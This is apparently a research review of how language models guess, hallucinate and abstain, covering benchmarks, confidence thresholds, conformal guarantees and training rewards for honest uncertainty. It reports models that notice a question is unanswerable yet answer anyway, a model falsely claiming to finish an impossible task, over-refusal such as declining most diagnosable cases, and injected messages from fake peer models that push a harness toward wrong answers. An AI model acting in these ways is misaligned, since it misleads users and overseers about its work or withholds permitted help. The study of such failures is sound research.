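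On SimpleQA, the more cautious model scored slightly lower on accuracy, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI released it anyway, which limits the theory because it shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower leaderboard score in return for far fewer wrong answers.

It is also unclear how much a stated penalty would help. To follow a rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", a model needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays after being told to respond only if it knew. Either its tendency to answer outweighed the instruction, or it overestimated its chance of being right. If it overestimated, a better scoring rule would not be enough.

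Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude. Their theory treats a biography with one false detail the same as one with ten, and it leaves out hedged answers and clarifying questions. They also point out that letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because an ordinary test still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

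### Measuring how often models guess

The most useful public figures on guessing come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

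Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain of the value as not attempted.

The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

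hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it is wrong overall.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first, with 79% correct and an overall score of 67. The difference means that about 12% of its answers were incorrect. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding in the published figures means that it could be several points higher or lower. The table compares it with three models from the first version of the test, and the last two columns follow from the published figures:

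| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (2026) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

The last column, which leaves out partly correct answers, is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still do badly in this column. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed far less than GPT-5 when it did not know, but it knew so little that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.2 still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't get right, but it was wrong much less often because there were fewer such questions.

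A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing anything. In an earlier set of *AA-Omniscience* results from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and an overall score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

Other tests define hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks what models write about people, places and other entities, divides the number of hallucinations by all questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. Dividing by only the questions each model didn't answer correctly, as Artificial Analysis does, would give 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

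### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reports that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". On AA-Omniscience, the source of the figure, this means that the model gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the questions it did not get right. Voss adds that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If Carbon gets 45% right, its wrong answers are 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. If it gets more right, that share is smaller. At most about 5% of the answers it gives are wrong.

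So the report makes the model look worse than it is on this test, but the result applies only to Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) published its launch results for high effort. At that time, Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. That fits the medium setting, where the rates for Carbon and Argon both round to 4%, but it doesn't fit the 11% that Huxiu gave.

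The figure also covers only short factual questions answered from memory. It doesn't measure how often Carbon invents details when it works with long documents, where several models in Roig's tests made up more as the input grew.

### Describing an image that is not there

Some questions have no answer because part of the input is missing. OpenAI tested models on such questions by deleting the images from prompts that asked about them. Its reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, according to Hetzscholdt, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

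The essay gives no result on this test for any later model, so it is unclear whether the improvement has lasted. It also reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. That figure comes from another organisation's test and can't be compared with the 9%, though Hetzscholdt treats it as a step backwards.

Missing input is common in ordinary use. An upload can fail, a scanned document may contain no readable text, or the harness may cut a file off at a token limit. The model receives what is left, often with no error message. A user who asked for a summary to avoid reading the file is unlikely to notice if the summary is invented. The harness can measure how much text it sent, so it is better placed than the model to report the problem.

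### Reasoning about questions with no answer

For questions that can't be answered, the evidence mostly does not support the idea that a model guesses more when it has less room to reason.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstaining. Some rest on a false premise or ask about the unknowable future. Others leave out essential information. One, for example, asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. For three of the benchmark's 20 datasets, the researchers took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

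Researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
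| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in abstention of 24%. The table shows that this figure is in percentage points, the average of 20 and 28. In relative terms, the models abstained about a third less often.

Reasoning training does not always do this much harm. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. In the Tülu 3 family of models, one training stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention by one point in the larger model and two in the smaller. The two models with large drops had both learned by imitating worked solutions. If nearly all of those solutions ended in an answer, the models may have learned that every problem has one, though the study does not test this.

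The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did, and they sometimes made up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but answer without saying so. More reasoning would not help a model that answers despite already having grounds to abstain.

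Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off s1.1's reasoning at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens, then made it write a final answer, which could be an abstention. With more reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a broadly similar pattern, although the limits made little difference on two of the four datasets because it usually finished before the lowest one.

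Raising o1's reasoning effort did not consistently make it abstain more often. On science questions with missing context, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at the default and 60% at high effort. On the two maths sets tested, the effort level changed the rate by at most 3 percentage points.

### Diagnosing too early

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) examines guessing in psychiatry, where a patient's notes may not yet support a diagnosis. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 anonymised case notes from a Romanian hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note had enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements.

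The models could read the whole note and had instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. For four of them, the researchers averaged five runs:

| Model | Diagnosed when information was insufficient | Abstained when it was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42 8B, a medical model | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0% | 58.3% |

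Mistral made the fewest unsupported diagnoses, but it declined more than half of the cases it could have diagnosed. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Mistral in a harness would therefore lead to fewer unsupported diagnoses but more unnecessary refusals.

In another version of the test, the researchers revealed each note section by section, as a doctor would learn about a patient, and asked for a diagnosis without mentioning the option to wait. When the psychiatrists wanted more information after the first section, GPT-5.4 requested it only about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than those made once there was enough evidence.

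Presacan and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time telling the model to wait or abstain if it was unsure. With thinking off, it diagnosed 24.2% of the cases that lacked enough information. The rate fell to 18.9% with a budget of 128 tokens, but rose again to 23.2% with 2,048 tokens.

These differences are too small to support a conclusion about budgets. Only about 9% of the notes had insufficient information, and the percentages correspond to 23, 18 and 22 cases out of 95. When the researchers repeated their main test with other models, the rates typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so a gap of five cases may well be chance.

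The longer budget made Gemini's diagnoses more accurate, but did not make it better at judging when to give one. With 2,048 tokens, it withheld a diagnosis almost as often when the case had enough information (71%) as when it had too little (about 77%).

### Reasoning about hard questions

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) report a result that seems to contradict these. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1 the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning, from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They then discarded every answer to which the model assigned a probability below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

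As the budget grew, R1's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though those answers included harder problems. At the 0.95 confidence threshold, few answers passed with a short budget, but most of them were correct. A longer budget produced more correct answers, though accuracy among the answers that passed sometimes fell because more answers passed.

The threshold mattered most when wrong answers lost points. With a penalty of 1, which the researchers call "Jeopardy odds" after the quiz show, discarding answers with confidence below 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. The two models improved at about the same rate without a penalty, but R1 did much better with large budgets under the penalty because its confidence was a better guide to which answers to keep.

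The models in these experiments had to answer every time, and a rule outside the model decided which answers to keep, so the results don't measure a model's own tendency to guess. With only 30 problems, the exact size of any effect is also uncertain.

### Hard or unanswerable

The results are consistent once hard questions are separated from unanswerable ones. On an AIME problem, more reasoning can raise the model's chance *p* of being right above the threshold *t*, and the model should then answer instead of abstaining. On a problem with its key facts deleted, *p* stays close to zero however long the model reasons. Extra reasoning can help only by revealing that those facts are missing, and it gives the model more opportunities to invent them.

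The patient in the psychiatric notes has a diagnosis, but the notes don't contain the evidence for it, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning can't replace an interview. The useful response is to ask for more information.

If a problem leaves out a number and the model invents one, it may still calculate the rest correctly and give its answer a high probability. A confidence threshold would then let the answer through. Jurayj and colleagues used only problems with answers, so their experiment can't show how often this happens.

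| Source | Questions | What changed | What decided whether to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Unanswerable, with answerable ones for comparison | Token budget, effort level | The model |
| Presacan and colleagues | Notes with and without enough information | Thinking budget | The model |
| Jurayj and colleagues | Hard but answerable | Token budget | A threshold outside the model |
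| Artificial Analysis | Hard but answerable | Effort level | The model |

It is still unclear whether a tighter limit on reasoning tokens makes a model guess more often on hard but answerable questions. None of these studies measured how often a model guessed on such questions at several different limits.

Artificial Analysis comes closest to measuring how reasoning effort affects guessing, because it tests the same model at several effort levels. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of questions correctly at its three highest levels and scored 64, 65 and 67 overall. These results imply a hallucination rate of 57% to 59% at all three levels, a difference well within rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at what was probably high effort. This suggests more guessing with more reasoning, but the two figures come from different dates and possibly different versions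 of the test. Neither comparison covers the low effort levels that a builder would choose to meet a short deadline.

A harness may force a model to guess by not allowing it to abstain. When Wang and colleagues cut reasoning short, 56% of the forced answers were right. If each right answer earned 1 point and each mistake lost 3, those answers would have lost an average of 0.76 points each, while "I don't know" would have lost nothing if the harness had accepted it.

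## Teaching and enforcing abstention

Developers can add abstention in three ways. The harness can withhold a finished answer if confidence in it is too low, or stop the model partway through its reasoning once success looks unlikely. Developers can also train the model to decline. The first two methods leave the model unchanged and work only as well as their confidence measure. Training can change how the model behaves, but it can also produce a model that declines everything.

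### Trading coverage for errors

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 72 right. Each answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the harness withholds every answer below a threshold:

| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72 | 28 | 28% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 68 | 17 | 20% | 4 |
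| 0.7 | 65% | 57 | 8 | 12% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 34 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold. The curve depends only on how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the model overstated every confidence by ten points, the curve would stay the same, because the builder could raise the threshold by ten points to compensate. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, about 28% of the answers would be wrong at any threshold.

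Even a perfect ranking has a price. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the smallest share of questions that a system must decline to reach a target error rate. If the model gets a share *μ* of all questions wrong and at most a share *α* of the answers given may be wrong, then

share declined ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

With *μ* = 0.28 and *α* = 0.05, the minimum abstention rate is 24.2%, or 25 of the 100 questions. The model in the table had to decline 60 to reach a 5% error rate. It declined 35 more than the minimum because its confidence was higher for some wrong answers than for some right ones.

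### Where the confidence number comes from

The cheapest source is the probability that the model computed for each token of its answer, if the provider releases it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from perplexity. For an answer of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*]

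Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token and 2 if it gave each one a probability of one half, so higher perplexity means lower confidence.

Reasoning distorts these probabilities because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before it writes the final version, so the final tokens look nearly certain. In one test, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*) found that token probabilities differed from the true accuracy by an average of 36 points. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal in that test, so a harness could have used them with a threshold chosen by experiment.

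A harness can also ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence changes with the format of the request. Agreement was about twice as good at separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but it took about ten times as much computation. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

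Other comparisons are less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the strongest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence gave the better risk-coverage curve. With so few questions, both differences could be due to chance. On 50 AIME problems, the harness could extract a stated confidence for only three. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers. A builder therefore has to plot the risk-coverage curve for the questions the system will get.

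### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the builder can promise a limit on errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied one of them to language models:

1. The builder collects *n* calibration questions with known answers, runs the system on them, and records each answer's confidence and whether it was right.
2. The builder picks the highest acceptable share of wrong answers, *α*, counting an abstention as not wrong.
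3. The software picks the lowest threshold at which the observed share of wrong answers, plus a correction of (1 − *α*)/*n*, is no more than *α*.

With 500 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the correction is 0.18 percentage points, so the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 10%. This holds for any model and any confidence signal, as long as the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning it could just as well have been one of them.

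The promise applies only to the average over all questions, so the system can do much worse on one kind of question if it does better on others. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains also keeps the promise. The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system does not answer. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.7 would therefore satisfy a 10% limit (ignoring the correction), although 12% of the answers users received were wrong.

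Xu and colleagues instead aim at the share of given answers that are right, which matters more to a user. They calculate it from three quantities that the calibration questions reveal:

P(right, if answered) = P(answered, if right) × P(right) / P(answered)

For the threshold of 0.7, this is (57/72) × 0.72/0.65, or 88%. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as exact, so the bound is approximate when there are few questions. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75% of the answers given under the method were correct.

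A guaranteed limit on errors also depends on who decides what counts as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. For each question, the harness drew 50 queries, grouped those that returned the same result and used the largest group's share as its confidence. A query is usually marked correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. This is lenient, because queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. The promised limit was 10%, but database experts judged that one model answered 20.0% of the questions wrongly and another 17.2%.

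Stricter automatic marking, which compares the queries on several databases, did not reliably identify wrong answers. Another AI model audited the answers that the lenient marking accepted and the strict marking rejected, and found a real error of meaning in only about a quarter of them. Many of the other disagreements came from vague questions or faulty reference queries.

The guarantee can also fail when the question stays the same but the context changes. In Hu and Su's *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions, and the harness kept every option whose probability passed a calibrated threshold. The kept options included the right one 90% of the time when the models answered alone, but only 74% of the time when the researchers added six invented messages in which other models endorsed the same wrong option.

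They also tested a safety rule under which the harness acts alone if only one option remains and asks a person if more than one does. When the messages had turned a right first choice into a wrong one, only the wrong option remained in 12% of cases for a pool of four models and in 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested. The harness would have acted on those wrong answers without asking anyone.

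Hu and Su did not test long inputs or short budgets, but the same problem could arise with either. If a builder sets a threshold using short documents and ample reasoning, the guarantee may not hold once the context window fills up or a deadline cuts the reasoning short. The calibration questions should have the same limits as the real ones.

### Leaving the decision to the model

It would be simpler to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, with the penalty stated in the prompt. Under the threshold rule for penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% sure when it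 is 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. An added instruction to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then took the decision away from the models and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled to make different penalties comparable:

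| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The outside threshold helped every model, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence differed from their real accuracy by 47 to 85 points on average, so even a perfect decision rule would have had little reliable information to use. The first half of Wang and colleagues' conclusion, that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, therefore doesn't hold on this exam.

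### Quitting partway through

Applying a threshold to finished answers saves no tokens, because the model has already generated them. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the harness abstain at any token. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the fallback some value *r* in between. At each token, the harness estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right given the text so far, and abstains if that chance is below *r*. For example, if passing the question to a stronger model is worth 0.3, the harness abstains when the estimated chance drops below 30%.

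To estimate *V*, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations. They trained it on finished solutions, labeling every token in a solution right or wrong according to the final answer. The probe has only about 10,000 parameters, so running it at each token adds almost no computation. It learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, which matters because a right intermediate result may still lead to a wrong answer, and vice versa.

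The rule can quit too soon. Suppose *V* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.3, but the next few lines will show whether the approach works. Quitting now is worth 0.3. Continuing, and quitting only if the approach fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.475, ignoring any penalty for the extra tokens. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is always at least as good as never quitting or deciding before the first token, but it is guaranteed to match a single later check only if a solution that looks bad can't recover before that check.

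They tested the rule on two small models from 2024. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it did better than earlier methods at every level of abstention. The gap was widest when the harness declined 90% of the problems:

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best earlier method, on the 10% answered | Quitting rule, on the 10% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
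| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

At this level of caution, Qwen would give about 9 right answers per 100 problems instead of 43. A milder setting on school maths is closer to what a builder might want. By declining 10% of the questions, the harness raised accuracy on the ones it answered from about 87% to 92%. Per 100 questions asked, that left about 7 wrong answers instead of 12 or 13.

Declining a question before the model starts saves all the tokens it would have spent answering. At 10% abstention, the quitting rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as declining at the start would have, and at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% as many. The saving at 10% abstention is only 6% to 9% of the total tokens the model would otherwise have used, if the abandoned solutions would have been of average length.

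The probe picks up signs of failure that are missing from the model's output. When the researchers asked the models whether they could answer correctly, the replies often didn't help in choosing which questions to decline. Lin and colleagues' agents likewise predicted failure only near the end of a run. A probe trained on school maths worked almost as well on the competition problems as a probe trained on those problems. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so only the developer or someone running an open-weight model can use it.

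### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the usual reward, like most tests, pays nothing for admitting uncertainty. Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model also states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

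reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it outputs 60%, the expected reward is 0.36. In general, if an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to output is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

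The logarithmic score, another common penalty for bad forecasts, lacks this second property. With it, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0, so a model could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model scored 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training, but RLCR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with ordinary training and 40 before either training. That is a large improvement, but a fixed threshold is still risky when confidence is off by 21 points. RLCR also doesn't make a model abstain, so the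 harness still has to apply a threshold.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) train the probabilities that a model assigns to multiple-choice options after reasoning, rather than the confidence it states. At thresholds where 20% of accepted answers were wrong, their four small models had coverage (the share of questions with an accepted answer) 12 to 38 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. The researchers used the test answers to find each threshold, so the improvement may be smaller when developers have to set one in advance.

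### Rewarding a safe way out

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GracefulRL, a method that trains a model to decide whether to attempt a question or fall back, for example by answering "I don't know". The model earns 1 for a success, 0 for an error and *c*, a value between 0 and 1, for a fallback. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns *p* on average, so the model should attempt the question when *p* is above *c* and fall back otherwise.

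The reward describes the right behaviour, but ordinary training often fails to produce it. The standard method, policy gradients, samples many responses to each task and makes those with higher rewards more likely. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Falling back then gets twice the average reward of trying, so training makes the model fall back more often, even on tasks it could have learned to solve. Soon it hardly tries at all, so training has almost no successes to reinforce.

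A calculation with only three possible outcomes shows how weak the signal becomes. Let *S*, *F* and *E* be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Policy gradients try to raise the average reward, *S* + *cF*. If the model chooses among the outcomes by softmax, the push towards success is

*S* × (1 − *S* − *cF*)

With *S* = 0.001, *F* = 0.998 and *c* = 0.4, this is 0.0006. The factor *S* in front makes the push vanish when successes are rare. GracefulRL instead maximises

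(1 − *c*) log *S* + *c* log(1 − *E*)

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the push towards success in the same situation is about 0.6, or a thousand times stronger. In practice, the successes on each task share a roughly fixed total weight, so a single success among 32 attempts still receives a large weight.

The new objective leads to slightly different behaviour from the original rewards. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a task and can choose only how often to attempt it, the objective is highest when the model always attempts tasks with *p* above *c* and attempts harder ones a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, that is 22% of the time, whereas under the original rewards the model would do best never to attempt the task. These extra attempts allow learning to continue,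 but they also produce errors.

Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. They used five values of *c* at once and ended each problem with a matching instruction, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). On AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at *c* = 0 and 8.9% at *c* = 0.8. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower at *c* = 0.8.

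Those figures imply that the careful model solved at most 17.8% of the problems and declined about three quarters. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, although with a fallback reward of 0.8 it should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. This may be partly because the objective allows attempts at hard problems.

The instructions worked because training had tied each one to a different reward. The models tested by Wang and colleagues had no such training, and a stated penalty of 100 points barely affected them. The effect of the instructions also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a combined score for catching unanswerable questions and still answering the answerable ones rose from 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 with the most careful one. An ordinary model of the same size scored 0.59.

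At the same error rate, GracefulRL also gave more right answers than RLCR with a threshold. But RLCR trained badly in this comparison. The smaller model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then fell while its calibration kept improving. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, so how well RLCR works may depend heavily on the model and the data.

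In Minesweeper, the model uncovers squares one by one and loses if it hits a mine. Clearing the board counts as a success, and staying alive without clearing it counts as a fallback. The 4-billion-parameter model played 500 new puzzles after each kind of training:

| Training | Fallback reward | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
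| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary policy gradients | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With a fallback reward of 0.5, the model hit fewer mines and cleared more boards. The model trained only for success hit most of its mines late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safe leads to positions that are easier to finish. However, a fallback reward of 0.25 slightly lowered success.

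The method can still collapse into always falling back. In a maze task with *c* = 0.8, a tiny network did this when it had 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it had 64. The proof that training keeps pushing the model towards success assumes exact probabilities. Real training has to estimate them from samples, and a batch with no successes has none to reinforce. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where each attempt takes far more compute.

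### Rewarding reasoning that stops

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often notice that a question lacks information and answer it anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models first mention the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continue. In a small study, 83 people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more for the unanswerable ones.

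The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to stop sooner. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence *k*, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Both a correct answer and a justified abstention count as right outcomes. A model scores 0.92 if it identifies the gap in sentence 10, abstains and stops after 12 sentences, but 0.63 if it abstains only after 40 sentences.

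The training made the reasoning 44% shorter. Abstention on unanswerable questions improved by 14.7% on average according to the abstract, and by 17.5 points according to the results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a reward that only penalised length.

The title overstates the role of efficiency, however. A reward for correct outcomes, with no term for length, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding justified abstentions may therefore account for much of the improvement. The clearer benefit of the efficiency term is that the model reaches the same decision with fewer tokens. On unanswerable questions, it averaged 591 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,170 for the model trained on outcomes alone.

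### The cost of abstaining too often

Each of these methods also withholds some right answers. In the invented example at the start, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 6 wrong answers and withholds 19 right ones. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, the higher threshold is better only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Less is lost by abstaining when there is a useful fallback, such as a stronger model.

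About 60% of Tsvilodub and colleagues' training questions were unanswerable. A model trained on such a mixture may decline too readily when nearly all of its users' questions have answers. Developers could miss this problem, so they also need to test the model on a realistic mixture.

A model can abstain more often without giving many fewer right answers. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, and nearly all of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers. The results don't show which part of the training caused the difference.

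Another risk, Davidov and colleagues warn, is that people may come to assume a model always abstains when it is unsure. The careful GracefulRL model declined three problems out of four, and at least a third of the answers it did give were wrong, yet someone who had watched it decline so often might reasonably trust them.

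## Verification steps and what they catch

When a model doesn't reliably abstain, a harness can check its answers before anyone uses them. A verifier is any separate step that does this, such as a second pass by the same model, a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. The table orders the automatic checks from the least to the most independent of the model that wrote the answer.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that get through |
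|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The question, the answer and a request to reconsider | The same answer or a revised one | Mistakes the model makes again on a second look |
| Fresh questions | Questions about single facts in the draft, without the draft | Short answers to compare with the draft | False facts the model repeats whenever asked |
| Voting | Several answers to the same question | The most common answer | Wrong answers that are more common than the right one |
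| Second model | The question and the answer | A score or a verdict | Mistakes both models make |
| Tests | A program and cases with known results | Pass or fail | Faults that none of the cases triggers |
| Proof checking | A formal statement and a formal proof | Accepted or rejected | A statement that differs from the intended one |

### Errors left and good answers lost

The detection rate *d* of a check is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of right answers it rejects. If a model gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, then among the answers that pass the check

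share wrong = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

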